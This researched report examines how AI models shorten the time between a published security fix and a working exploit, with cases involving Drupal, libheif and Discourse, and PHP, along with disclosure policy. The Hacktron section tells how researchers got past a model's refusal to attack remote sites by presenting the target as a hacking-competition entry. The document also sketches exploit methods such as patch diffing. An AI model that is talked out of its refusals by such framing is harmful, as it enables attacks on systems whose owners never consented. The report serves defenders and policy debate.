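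The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in what looks like ordinary input. Here the attacker could ask the database yes-or-no questions and piece together its contents from the answers. Claude's first five attempts failed because the injected command did not fit the syntax of the surrounding one, and a human researcher had to nudge it. The server's error message included the failed database command, which helped to show what was wrong. After two more refinements, the exploit extracted the administrator's hashed password at 18:03, 51 minutes after the update appeared. Claude had used less than $10 worth of computing. The same exploit failed on the updated version.

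Itai Goldman, Miggo's co-founder, estimated in SC Media that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days. Miggo sells protection for the period before customers can patch, so it has an interest in making that period look dangerous. It also writes in its timeline that the exploit ran code on the server, but the steps it describes only read from the database. Still, the first public exploit that Miggo found on GitHub appeared about 12 hours after the patch. Tenable's *CVE-2026-9082* notes that somebody published a proof of concept for detecting the flaw on the day of the release, and that people were sharing the changed lines on social media within hours.

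By 22 May the security firm Imperva had counted more than 15,000 attempted attacks on nearly 6,000 sites in 65 countries, according to Clubic's *Universités, mairies, sites .gouv.fr* (2026). Many must have failed, since the SQL injection worked only on sites that used a PostgreSQL database. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that day.

The announcement helped both sides. Administrators had two days to prepare, and customers of Drupal Steward, a firewall service, were already protected against the known forms of the attack. Miggo knew exactly when to watch and which versions to watch. But an attacker looking for the flaw during those two days would have had to search all of Drupal's core, with a far vaguer hint than Madhavapeddy gave his agent. The security team evidently thought advance notice was worthwhile, because it announced another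 critical release, due on 14 October, in the same way (TheDropTimes, *Drupal Core Critical Security Update Scheduled for 14 October 2026*, 2026).

In November attackers were exploiting a flaw in Drupal's installer. *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI scanner had found the flaw for defenders and that CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it. The attacks alone don't show whether the attackers learned of the flaw from the fix.

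### The image library behind OpenAI's forum

Drupal's administrators knew that they needed an update. But the people who had to pass on the fix for libheif, a library that decodes HEIF and HEIC photographs, may not have known it was a fix.

Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the security firm's researchers broke into OpenAI's help forum in July. The forum ran on Discourse, a widely used discussion platform. When a user uploaded a HEIC image, Discourse passed it to the conversion tool ImageMagick, which passed it to libheif. An attacker could therefore send data of their choice to libheif by uploading a picture.

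On 23 July the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the container image that Discourse distributes and asked it to inspect the copy of libheif inside. The model found that the copy lacked security fixes from newer versions. One unfixed flaw let a specially made image overwrite memory outside the space set aside for it, which can allow an attacker to run code.

Opus 4.8 wrote an exploit the next day, but it worked only with address space layout randomisation switched off. This standard protection puts a program's data at unpredictable places in memory. Several further attempts to get around the protection failed. That evening Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which produced a working exploit for a Mac within three hours and then adapted it to Discourse. By the next morning the researchers could run code on their own Discourse server by uploading an image. Opus 5 refused to attack remote sites,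 so they disguised their own hosted forum as a target in a hacking competition and let the model continue. They used the resulting script on OpenAI's forum.

A second flaw, in OpenAI's login system, let them get from the forum into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in there. They took over an employee's account, used Codex to open a harmless pull request in OpenAI's internal code, and then stopped. The libheif flaw only got them into the forum, and Hacktron says breaking into any other service with the same login would have worked just as well.

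### How far the records bear this out

Debian's *DSA-6417-1* confirms that Debian 13 shipped a vulnerable version of libheif, 1.19.8, until an update that fixed twelve flaws at once. Hacktron dates that update to 8 August, two weeks after the break-in. According to Hacktron, Discourse's image contained version 1.19.7 because it used Debian 12, but Debian's *CVE-2026-62292* lists 1.15.1 as the version in Debian 12. Discourse may have taken its copy from somewhere else, in which case Debian's delay did not leave the forum exposed.

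Discourse published a security advisory on 28 July. TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026) reports that Discourse rated the image flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and began to isolate its image processing from the rest of the system. OpenAI said, in a comment printed in Hacktron's timeline, that its $6,500 reward was for the flaw on OpenAI's side and that its rules had excluded tests against the forum. Discourse has therefore confirmed the image flaw and OpenAI the login flaw, but the account of how the researchers combined them comes from Hacktron.

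The sources disagree on whether the fix was silent. Hacktron says that libheif's developers had changed the faulty code the year before without describing the change as a security fix, and that the flaw received no CVE. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-32882, which became public on 19 May 2026 with a fix in version 1.22.0. He does not explain how he matched the flaw to the CVE. The CVE may describe a different flaw in libheif, or somebody may have registered it long after the code changed.

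If Hacktron is right, Debian's maintainers had no signal that they needed to backport the change, which the researchers suggest as a possible reason for the delay. If Cornelißen is right, the fix had been publicly labelled for 65 days when Hacktron's model found it missing from Debian, and Debian took another 16 days to ship it, so the label was not enough to get it shipped promptly. Ubuntu was quicker with at least one of the twelve flaws. Its *USN-8479-1* (2026) shows that Ubuntu shipped a fix for CVE-2026-47178 on 29 June, 40 days before Debian.

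Discourse's developers could also easily have missed the problem. Cornelißen points out that libheif is not in Discourse's own list of dependencies because it came in through ImageMagick and the base image, so a scan of that list would not have found it.

Hacktron later used libheif flaws against other companies' products, including Slack and GitHub Enterprise. According to Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, getting from first probe to running code took one to three days per target with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. The two-month project cost less than $3,000 in model usage. The researchers know of only one company, Shopify, that noticed them, despite uploading thousands of images and repeatedly crashing the targets' image processors. Criminals could also have used the same flaws earlier without being noticed. Hacktron did the Discourse work with generally available models, although restricted models existed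 by then.

### Finding the fixes that nobody labelled

Opus 4.8 already had a suspect library to inspect, but someone looking for silent fixes in general has to pick them out from ordinary commits, the individual changes that programmers record in a repository. Researchers first built classifiers for this, programs that learn from thousands of sorted examples which changes are likely to be security fixes. *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these classifiers with general language models, using 12,000 security fixes and 23,000 other changes from 313 open-source projects.

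They tried six language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, in several arrangements. In the table, accuracy is the share of all changes that a method sorted correctly, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary changes it wrongly flagged.

| Method | Accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 70–75% | 15–46% |
| Language model, shown the changed code | 43–60% | 14–26% |
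| Language model, also shown the commit message and any CVE number | 49–64% | 17–29% |
| Agent that can look up details of the change | 41–58% | 10–20% |

The arrangement that includes the CVE number helps little with silent fixes, because they have no CVE number when an attacker would want to find them.

Accuracy also doesn't show how many security fixes a method catches, but the study's precision and F1 scores allow an estimate. Precision, P, is the share of alarms that are real. Recall, R, is the share of security fixes that raise an alarm. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), so R = F1 × P/(2P − F1). For the agent using GPT-4o, P was 0.86 and F1 was 0.56, which gives a recall of about 41%. PatchFinder, the classifier with the highest accuracy, has a recall of about 94% by the same calculation, but its false-alarm rate is 46%.

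Suppose a project accepts 1,000 commits a week, ten of which fix security flaws. With its false-alarm rate of 14.4%, the GPT-4o agent would flag about 143 of the 990 ordinary commits and four of the ten fixes, so one alarm in 37 would be real. PatchFinder would catch nine of the ten fixes but raise about 454 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 50 would be real. The study's precision of 86% would not hold for such a project, because security fixes made up a much larger share of the test.

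Reading 147 flagged commits a week is a lot of work for a person, but an attacker can have a second agent try to build a proof of concept for each. At the $4 per attempt that Pu and colleagues reported for the Linux kernel, this would cost about $590 a week, or $1,850 for PatchFinder's longer list. The actual cost might be higher, since an agent working on a false alarm has nothing to find and will often run until it reaches its limit. But the attacker loses only money on false alarms, because it is easy to tell whether an input crashes the old version and not the new one.

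These rates are probably out of date. Han and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens, a few hundred words, which leaves little room to reason about a complicated change. Their agents could look up information about a commit but could not run the code. Newer models that can do both should miss fewer fixes. Distributions could also use them to search the projects they package for fixes they have failed to backport.

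### What maintainers can do

Drupal prepares fixes in private, so users can install a fix as soon as attackers can read it. Madhavapeddy would normally have done the same, but he wanted more reviewers than a private fix gets. Review matters because attackers look for incomplete fixes, though each additional reviewer might also leak the flaw.

If the fix has to be public, the maintainer can shorten the time until the release. Discourse received Hacktron's report on a Saturday and had a fix on Monday. In InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy identifies faster patching and release as the main need. He acknowledges that this has limits for a library such as cohttp. Google can send an update straight to Chrome users, but the OCaml developers don't control the programs that contain their code, and each of those programs needs a new version too.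 If that takes a long time, a project can switch off the affected feature. The developers of Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, did so when the libheif flaws turned out to affect it. According to their advisory, reproduced in Docker's *GHSA-2xp9-vwfh-vxw4*, Next.js stops optimising images in the related AVIF format until a fix has spread.

Withholding the regression test until the update is available does little harm, but it also has little benefit, because the models in the Firefox experiment succeeded without the maintainers' tests. Distributions do lose one way to check that a backport works.

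One argument for not labelling security fixes is that labels help attackers find them, and removing the commit messages did make the Linux agent less successful. But labels also help defenders find the fixes. Han and colleagues give the example of CVE-2024-11680, a flaw that let attackers change a server's configuration. The developers committed a fix in May 2023, but the CVE did not appear until November 2024. Most affected systems were still vulnerable by then, and attackers exploited the flaw widely.

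Which consideration weighs more depends on how users get their updates. Suppose that a silent fix delays the first exploit from day 1 to day 10. A browser that updates itself on day 3 is exposed for two days if the fix is labelled and not at all if it is silent. A server whose administrator installs security updates within seven days, and all other updates on day 90, is exposed for six days if the fix is labelled and 80 if it is silent. Silent fixes therefore make sense for software that updates itself, but are dangerous when an administrator relies on the label to decide how soon to install an update.

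A project can also publish a fix without comment and label it plainly as a security fix only when it releases the update, since most users can do little with the label before then. This would have suited cohttp. It would help libheif less, because distributions release their own updates at different times, and a label that prompts Debian to start work also alerts anyone who wants to attack Debian's users.

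Since February 2024, the Linux kernel's developers have issued their own CVE numbers, and they assign one to any bug fix that might affect security once the fix is in a stable version of the kernel. They reason that almost any kernel bug could be exploitable, and that the person who fixes it often cannot tell. This avoids the failure that Hacktron describes, in which a security fix gets no number because nobody thought to ask for one. But it produces thousands of CVEs a year, most of which no attacker will ever use, so administrators and attackers can no longer tell from the number alone which fixes are urgent. The kernel developers advise installing every stable update, but organisations that have to test each update first cannot always keep up, and must prioritise the fixes themselves.

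## Devices that will never be patched: unsupported routers and industrial equipment

A defender-only window gives makers time to write fixes and owners time to install them. It helps very little when the device is a router from 2010 whose maker stopped writing fixes years ago. An administrator who installs a fix on day 90 is late, but the exposure ends that day, whereas the old router usually stays exposed indefinitely.

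### Why no fix comes

Devices usually stop getting patches because the maker has ended support. Manufacturers update a device's firmware, its built-in software, for a limited number of years, but the hardware may last much longer. Sometimes the company has gone out of business, or an open-source project's only maintainer has quit, so anyone who finds a flaw has nobody to report it to.

Some chips hold firmware in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Others accept only updates that carry the maker's digital signature. The signature requirement stops attackers from installing their own firmware, but once the maker is gone, it also stops the owner from installing anyone else's fix.

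Some equipment can be updated only during a planned shutdown, so its owners have to wait until the next one for protection. For devices that will never get a patch, D in the formula (the date the owner protects the system) is the day the device leaves the network or its owner finds another way to shield it.

### Old routers as criminal proxies

On 7 May 2025 the FBI warned the public that criminals were taking over end-of-life routers. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) describes TheMoon, malware first found on routers in 2014. The malware scans for open ports, the numbered channels on which a device accepts connections, and sends a command to a vulnerable script on the router without needing a password. The infected router then contacts the criminals' server, which may instruct it to look for more routers to infect.

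Criminals use the router as a proxy, which relays their traffic. If someone steals cryptocurrency through it, the website they steal from records the router's address instead of theirs. The FBI published a technical alert the same day, *Cyber Criminal Services Target End-of-Life Routers to Launch Attacks* (2025), about 5Socks and Anyproxy, two services that sold this kind of access. CyberInsider lists the Linksys E1200, WRT610N and E4200 among the vulnerable models. Law enforcement appears to have seized both services' domains, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), but seizing domains doesn't repair the routers.

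WaterISAC's *FBI FLASH* (2025), a summary for water utilities, notes that these attackers broke in through known flaws, so they did not need a leak. A new finding from an AI model therefore increases the danger less for an old router than for a current phone, but it can still increase it. Some of the routers infected by a new variant of TheMoon had remote administration switched on, which lets someone change the settings from the internet. The FBI advises owners to switch it off, but a new flaw that worked without remote administration would expose even the owners who had followed that advice.

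Owners also have little reason to act. A hijacked router may overheat or drop connections, but it often keeps working, and the thefts it helps hide happen to other people.

### The US order to remove them

State hackers use the same kind of device for a different purpose. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that they use unsupported edge devices to reach the modern, supported systems behind them. Because an edge device, such as a router or firewall, sits at the boundary of a network and is reachable from outside, one old device can undo some of the benefit of patching everything else.

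On 5 February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders US federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices. The Hacker News' *CISA Orders Removal of Unsupported Edge Devices to Reduce Federal Network Risk* (2026) and Federal News Network's *CISA tells agencies to identify, upgrade unsupported edge devices* (2026) give the steps:

| Time allowed | What agencies must do |
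|---|---|
| Immediately | Update supported devices that run outdated software, unless this would harm critical functions |
| 3 months (May 2026) | Report which devices on CISA's list of unsupported products they have |
| 12 months (February 2027) | Remove the listed devices and make an inventory of other devices that are losing support |
| 18 months (August 2027) | Remove the remaining unsupported edge devices |
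| 24 months (February 2028) | Have a permanent process for spotting devices before their support ends |

Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, explained that agencies might need to buy new equipment and that a year lets them spread the cost over more than one budget. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the order also covers network hardware that contractors manage and services that they host for agencies. It does not bind companies, hospitals, states or households.

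The force of CISA's directive is a little uncertain, even within the government. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* (2026) says the directive is legally binding but carries no fines, and that CISA and the White House budget office track compliance. According to CyberScoop, CISA has no authority to make agencies carry out such orders, though they usually try to.

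CISA is keeping its device list private. Andersen explained that the list covers products common in the federal government, so it would not fit other organisations well. Publishing it would presumably also have shown attackers which obsolete products to look for in federal networks. A hospital that wants to know whether its firewall is still supported therefore has to ask the vendor.

Under the directive, agencies remove a whole class of devices because somebody will eventually find flaws in them, so they don't have to wait for a particular flaw to be found. Removal requires no secrecy, which makes it a better fit for unsupported devices than an embargo.

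### Machines that cannot stop

Replacing a power station's control system is much harder than replacing a router, which takes an afternoon once the new one has arrived. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella was asked about recent outages and warned that "there is a lot of stuff in our critical infrastructure that's unpatchable". TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO warns AI tools are forcing companies to deploy emergency patches* quotes his examples: firmware, chillers, and heating and ventilation systems, all connected to the internet. Chillers supply the cold water that keeps data-centre servers from overheating, so an attacker who stopped them could shut down fully patched computers.

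Nadella gave no figures for how much equipment he meant. BuzzArena's *Microsoft alerte sur des infrastructures critiques impossibles à mettre à jour* distinguishes two kinds of "unpatchable" equipment. The makers of some old industrial installations have stopped issuing updates, while transport networks have equipment that runs continuously, so operators may have to halt part of the service to repair a flaw.

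Xiao and colleagues add medical devices to the list. They identify three obstacles to patching: fixed maintenance windows, firmware that only the vendor can change, and guarantees of uninterrupted operation. Suppose a factory stops once a year for maintenance, and a fix for its controllers comes out a month after the last stop. The factory must wait eleven months to install it. An attacker with a strong model may need only hours to build an exploit from the fix, so the controllers could be vulnerable for nearly all of that time.

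A defender-only window can help operators of industrial equipment if they hear about a fix early enough to reschedule the planned shutdown in which they would install it. If a machine will never get a fix, the only work its operator can schedule is replacing it.

Attackers already target this equipment. On 7 April 2026 the FBI and five other US bodies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting programmable logic controllers across US critical infrastructure. These small computers run pumps, valves and production lines.

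### How a fix for a new model exposes an old one

Makers reuse code from one generation of a product to the next, so a flaw in the current model is often present in older ones. When the maker fixes the current model, an attacker can find the faulty function by patch diffing and check whether the last firmware for the old model also contains it. Owners of the current model can protect themselves by installing the update, but the fix also helps attackers target the old model, which won't get one.

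A patch for supported software can reveal a flaw in unsupported versions, as happened with Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in the file-sharing code of the Windows versions it still supported. XP had the same flaw, but only customers with special paid contracts could get a fix. Microsoft released an XP fix to everyone in May, the day after the WannaCry worm struck, so for two months attackers could have used the March update to find a flaw that most XP users could not patch. WannaCry itself relied on a leaked exploit, not on the patch, and most of its victims ran Windows 7 and had not installed the available March update.

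Unlike Microsoft, few makers return to a product they have abandoned. In September 2025 attackers were exploiting two flaws in Cisco's ASA firewalls, one of which let them run their own code on the device. CISA (2025) announced an emergency directive giving agencies until the end of 26 September to upgrade the models that would stay in service and disconnect those without support. These attackers knew of the flaws before Cisco's fix existed, but the fix gave everyone else a way to study them, and organisations that kept an old model running had no matching update.

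### A fleet of 1,000 machines

A hypothetical example shows how secrecy helps some machines more than others. A company has 1,000 machines with the same flaw, and the maker releases a fix on day 0. The company updates 700 machines on day 7 and 200 on day 90. The last 100 cannot take the fix, and the company replaces them after five years (day 1,825). One machine exposed for one day counts as one machine-day.

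| When attackers have an exploit | 700 machines, updated on day 7 | 200 machines, updated on day 90 | 100 machines, replaced on day 1,825 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the fix | 25,900 | 24,000 | 185,500 |
| Day 1 | 4,200 | 17,800 | 182,400 |
| Day 30 | 0 | 12,000 | 179,500 |
| Day 90 | 0 | 0 | 173,500 |

If the finding leaks a month before the fix, the 900 updatable machines have 49,900 machine-days of exposure. This falls to 22,000 if attackers first get an exploit one day after the fix, and to zero if they get it 90 days after, so secrecy is clearly worth having for these machines. The other 100 can't be updated, so they are exposed from the day attackers have the exploit until the company replaces them. Delaying attackers from day 1 to day 90 shortens that exposure by 89 days out of 1,824, or about 5%.

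Replacing the 100 machines after one year instead of five would prevent 146,000 machine-days of exposure, even if attackers had an exploit on day 1. That is about 16 times as many as the extra 89 days of secrecy would prevent for the same machines.

Replacing unsupported devices can take much longer than the defender-only window. If an agency learns of a flaw in its old routers on the first day of a 90-day window and takes the 12 to 18 months that CISA allows to replace them, the routers will be exposed for nine to 15 months after the window ends, even if nobody leaks the flaw early. The agency also has to know about the flaw, which depends on somebody deciding to tell it.

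### Whom to tell when nobody will write a fix

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the manufacturer will write a fix. If no fix is coming, whoever found the flaw has to choose another way to handle it.

Publishing a flaw in an old router helps attackers immediately, while most owners will never read the announcement. This makes secrecy attractive, but it works only until someone else finds the flaw. If there is a 2% chance each month that an attacker finds it, the chance that one finds it within five years is about 70%. The 2% is a guess, but it will probably rise as capable models spread. Whoever first found the flaw also has to keep the details secure for all those years, with no date after which a leak stops mattering.

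A private warning lets owners disconnect or replace a vulnerable device before attackers learn of the flaw. This is the best choice when the owners are few and known, as with a turbine controller used at 40 power stations. It hardly works for home routers, because nobody has a list of the people who bought them, although an internet provider knows which routers it rented out. Warning more owners also raises the chance that one of them will pass the warning on.

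Google's Project Zero, a team that finds flaws in other companies' software, is testing public warnings that leave out technical details. It announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish the maker's name, the product and the date the disclosure deadline expires (Willis, 2025). The trial includes Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws. Project Zero designed these notices for products whose makers can still fix them, but a similar notice about an unsupported router would reach owners whom nobody can contact directly. Attackers would also learn from it where to search, and Madhavapeddy's experience with cohttp suggests that a capable model may not need much more. The notice would reveal little, though, if the product were already known to be full of old flaws.

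The argument for full disclosure is that owners need the details of a flaw to protect themselves. Google (2010) argued that if a critical flaw is still unfixed after 60 days, users are best served by enough detail to decide whether to switch off a service or restrict access to it. An owner told only that a controller has a flaw cannot tell which service to switch off. The details also let security companies write filters and other programmers attempt a fix. But attackers get the details on the same day and may act on them before owners do.

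The compromise is to publish the protective step, such as "switch off remote administration", without describing the flaw. Even this helps attackers narrow their search, and more precise advice helps them more. It still looks like the best option for household devices, because a general warning to replace the device reveals little about the flaw and the one useful setting is usually easy to change. For industrial equipment with known owners, a private warning should come first, with a fixed date for a public one so that owners who ignore the private warning do not prevent others from being told.

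### What the AI developers' policies provide for

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) has no separate rule for unsupported software. Under its general rules, Anthropic aims to pass a finding to an outside coordinator if the maintainer has not replied within 30 days, and to publish it after a deadline, normally 90 days. A flaw in an abandoned open-source project would therefore become public after about three months, still unfixed. Anthropic can depart from these rules for a "compelling security-related reason". The lack of any possible fix could reasonably count as one, but the policy does not mention that case.

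Anthropic's disclosure policy covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorisation to test it, which a router maker that has gone out of business can't give. The policy also applies only to flaws that Anthropic itself finds, so a utility that uses a restricted model to examine its own ageing controllers has to look elsewhere for guidance on whom to tell.

The scale of the problem in open-source software is hard to judge from the available figures. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had responded to 3,635 and fixed 629, which leaves 4,458 without a known fix. Most of these are probably still in the queue, and some may be false alarms. The 1,452 reports without a reply are more likely to involve abandoned projects, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) notes that maintainers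 are receiving more reports than before, so many of those who haven't replied may just be busy. Maintainers also decline to fix some real flaws, for example when the affected code is rarely reachable.

At first, Anthropic did not publish every unfixed finding when its deadline passed. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten that were still secret after more than 90 days. Such a delay might be sensible for an unfixable flaw, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic delayed for that reason, because the public record of an undisclosed finding does not name the project.

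Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the team publishes a flaw's details after 90 days if the vendor has been unable to fix it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how OpenAI reports flaws in open-source and commercial software, including those its AI agents find, to vendors and maintainers. The procedure assumes there is a vendor or maintainer to receive the report.

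### Protecting a device without a fix

An owner can isolate an unpatchable device by disconnecting it from the internet and most of the internal network. This works for a chiller or a laboratory instrument, which can do its main job without the internet. An attacker already inside the building's network or a technician's infected laptop may still reach it. Isolation doesn't work for a router, which has to connect to the internet to do its job. Its owner can at most close the services that outsiders don't need, such as remote administration.

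The owner can also block requests that resemble the attack by putting a filter in front of the device. Whoever writes the filter has to know about the flaw, so this protection isn't possible if the finder tells no one. Filters also miss variations of an attack, just as Roundcube's first fix missed other spellings of the same network addresses. And the filter usually runs on another edge device, which will eventually lose support too.

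Third parties write fixes for some abandoned products. OpenWrt, an open-source operating system, can replace the maker's firmware on many routers, and ACROS Security sells small patches for old versions of Windows through its 0patch service. Neither helps when a device accepts only firmware signed by its maker. Owners also have to trust the outside programmer, and publishing a third-party fix exposes the flaw to patch diffing, just as publishing the maker's own fix would.

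CISA advises owners who can't replace a device immediately to at least install the last firmware its maker released. That fixes the flaws known at the time, which would have prevented many of the router infections, but it doesn't fix flaws that a model finds later. In guidance quoted by Federal News Network, the NCSC warns that protective measures for obsolete products have limits, and that over time even relatively unskilled attackers will be able to exploit new flaws in these products.

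Replacing the device ends the exposure for that owner, if the new one has years of support left. But if the owner sells the old device or gives it away, it may go back online with someone who never received the warning.

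## A broken embargo: the PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, appeared on public forums two days before the planned fix. The person who wrote the best-known post said his contact had told him there was no embargo.

### From a stalled bug to a working attack

The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language's development, had known since 2024 that PHP could go wrong when it ran out of memory, but its developers had not found a way to exploit the problem or a complete fix. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the Californian security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 at the Foundation's request. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives people access to its models to look for flaws in open-source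 software.

Calif's researcher Ryan Austin worked with GPT-5.6 Sol. He had several possible lines of attack by 1 August, according to Calif's own chronology, as summarised in OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026). Calif reported the first flaw to PHP on 11 August, sent a working demonstration three days later and reported the second flaw on 21 August.

Both flaws arise when a serious error interrupts PHP during a web request. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) explains that in the first, CVE-2026-109618, PHP runs out of memory while setting up a request's data, and its clean-up code then treats the half-finished data as valid. In the second, CVE-2026-109619, information from one request survives after PHP has freed the memory that held it, and a later request may use it. Either flaw can let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. The maintainers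 rated both 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

OpenAI staff also found an exploitable flaw on 11 August, and the Google-owned security company Wiz sent PHP an independent report on 24 August. Austin said he had used only models and tools that other people could get. An attacker might therefore have found the flaws without a leak, which makes it harder to tell whether the attack attempt that Amazon recorded on 17 October resulted from one.

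### Who knew in advance

Fixing the flaws required major changes to PHP's engine and took two months. OpenAI says it coordinated the work among researchers, PHP's maintainers, security companies and government agencies. Linux distributions and companies that support old PHP versions received the patches early so they could prepare their own packages. The release was due on 22 October at 14:00 UTC, according to the Foundation's statement of 21 October, as relayed by Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

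The text of the embargo does not seem to be public. Security teams usually mark such warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely information may be shared. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), TLP:RED is for named recipients only, TLP:AMBER for an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, TLP:GREEN for a trusted community, and TLP:CLEAR for anyone. The labels have no legal force. It is unclear which label, if any, the PHP warning carried. The difference between RED and AMBER would have mattered greatly, because a hosting company may pass an AMBER warning to clients who have never dealt with PHP's maintainers.

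People who knew of the flaws disagreed on the date. TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact* (2026) quotes Benjamin Harris, head of the security firm watchTowr, who gave the planned time as Thursday 22 October at 11 am US Eastern time, an hour later than the Foundation's. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems wrote that details were due on 20 October. The plan may have changed, or people may have garbled the date as they passed it on.

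### Twenty-three hours without a fix

The CVE numbers began to spread on forums and social media at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. A user called petecooper posted them on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, the user claimed in the now-deleted post that PHP would disclose two flaws on 22 October. Both were said to let attackers run code remotely, have the maximum severity of 10.0, and affect versions back to PHP 5. The user gave the correct date but overstated the severity.

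Roth then posted on X that he was sharing what he knew "since the news is already out", and added that only PHP 8 would receive patches. WatchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real but withheld the technical details. In *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, the security company Akamai defends watchTowr's restraint and criticises a researcher who published a proof of concept before the fix. But watchTowr's confirmation also helped attackers, because they now knew that an anonymous forum post was not a hoax.

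The table combines the Foundation's times, Amazon's findings and Cloudflare's account. Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026) quotes Amazon's findings, and The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* includes Cloudflare's account.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers | About 4 days |
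| 20 October, about 15:00 | CVE numbers spread online | 23 hours |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the release and moves it to 21 October | 18.5 hours |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake | 18 hours |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Earliest proof of concept that Amazon found that day | 12 hours |
| 21 October, about 05:00 | Cloudflare switches on firewall rules against the attack | 9 hours |
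| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix | 6 hours 19 minutes |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix | – |

The first leak, a forum post, gave the affected versions and described what an attacker could do. This was very little, but more than the PHP Foundation thinks a maintainer should reveal. *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (PHP Foundation, 2026), published in August, advises projects that announce a security release in advance to reveal only its date, not what the flaw does or which parts and versions of the software it affects.

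Amazon's earliest proof of concept that day came about 11 hours after the numbers began to spread. Copies of Calif's video had been circulating for six hours by then, and the Foundation thinks they helped people work out the attack. *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (iTnews, 2026) reports that a researcher posted what he claimed were full details and two proofs of concept within hours of the first leak, though iTnews could not confirm that they worked. The 11 hours therefore don't show how long it takes to find the flaws from the post alone, although Madhavapeddy's trial with cohttp suggests that a rough description can help a lot.

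### How a secret loses its condition

Petecooper later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he is a self-employed consultant with no connection to the organisations involved, and he wanted to tell people who follow PHP's regular four-week release cycle that this update was urgent. "My contact had told me there was no embargo," he wrote, "and her contact had told her the same thing."

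If his account is right, at least two people passed the news along before he posted it, and the first did so without saying it was confidential. Nobody has publicly identified that first person, who may have broken the embargo knowingly. But the news could also have spread this way without any dishonesty. For example, an engineer at a hosting company might tell a friend elsewhere to keep Thursday free for a serious PHP update and forget to say that this is confidential. If a third person then asks the friend whether there is an embargo, the friend, who has not heard of one, says no. The third person now wrongly believes there is no embargo, despite having asked.

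A Traffic Light label is part of a message, so it is easily lost when someone retells the contents in conversation. The version without the condition is also likely to spread furthest. Most people who hear the condition won't pass the news on, while those who don't hear it have a good reason to tell others, since anyone who runs a website would want to know.

Leaks from other sources were already circulating, so PHP would probably have had to bring the release forward even if Petecooper had kept quiet.

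Calif had found the flaws itself, so the people who posted its video certainly knew about the embargo. They deleted the video, but others had already copied it. Hackaday mentions a similar mistake from about the same time, when a batch of Linux kernel bugs went to the public mailing list instead of the private security list. Requiring a second person to approve anything posted about an embargoed flaw might have prevented either accident, though clearer labels would not have.

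### Chainguard publishes early

Chainguard, which supplies ready-built container images of open-source software, had received the patches in advance like the other distributors. It published images containing the fix 6 hours and 19 minutes before the new release time, and more than 30 hours before the original one. The CVE numbers had already been public for almost 17 hours when Chainguard published the images, though some press accounts blame the company for starting the crisis.

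The Foundation objected that attackers could now analyse the compiled fix while most users had no update to install. It accused Chainguard of disregarding weeks of coordinated work. 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP* reports that Elizabeth Barron, the Foundation's executive director, told Politico she was disappointed but hoped to rebuild trust.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised on LinkedIn but defended the decision. He said he had first talked to several other researchers, had released the fix to the public and not just to customers, and had told the group immediately afterwards. In a Politico interview relayed by Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*, he argued that attackers were already exploiting the flaw, which others disputed. Lorenc also denied making other defenders' work harder, but acknowledged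 that how much evidence justifies breaking an embargo is a "grey zone". A later article, Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, calls the early release an accident, which doesn't fit his account.

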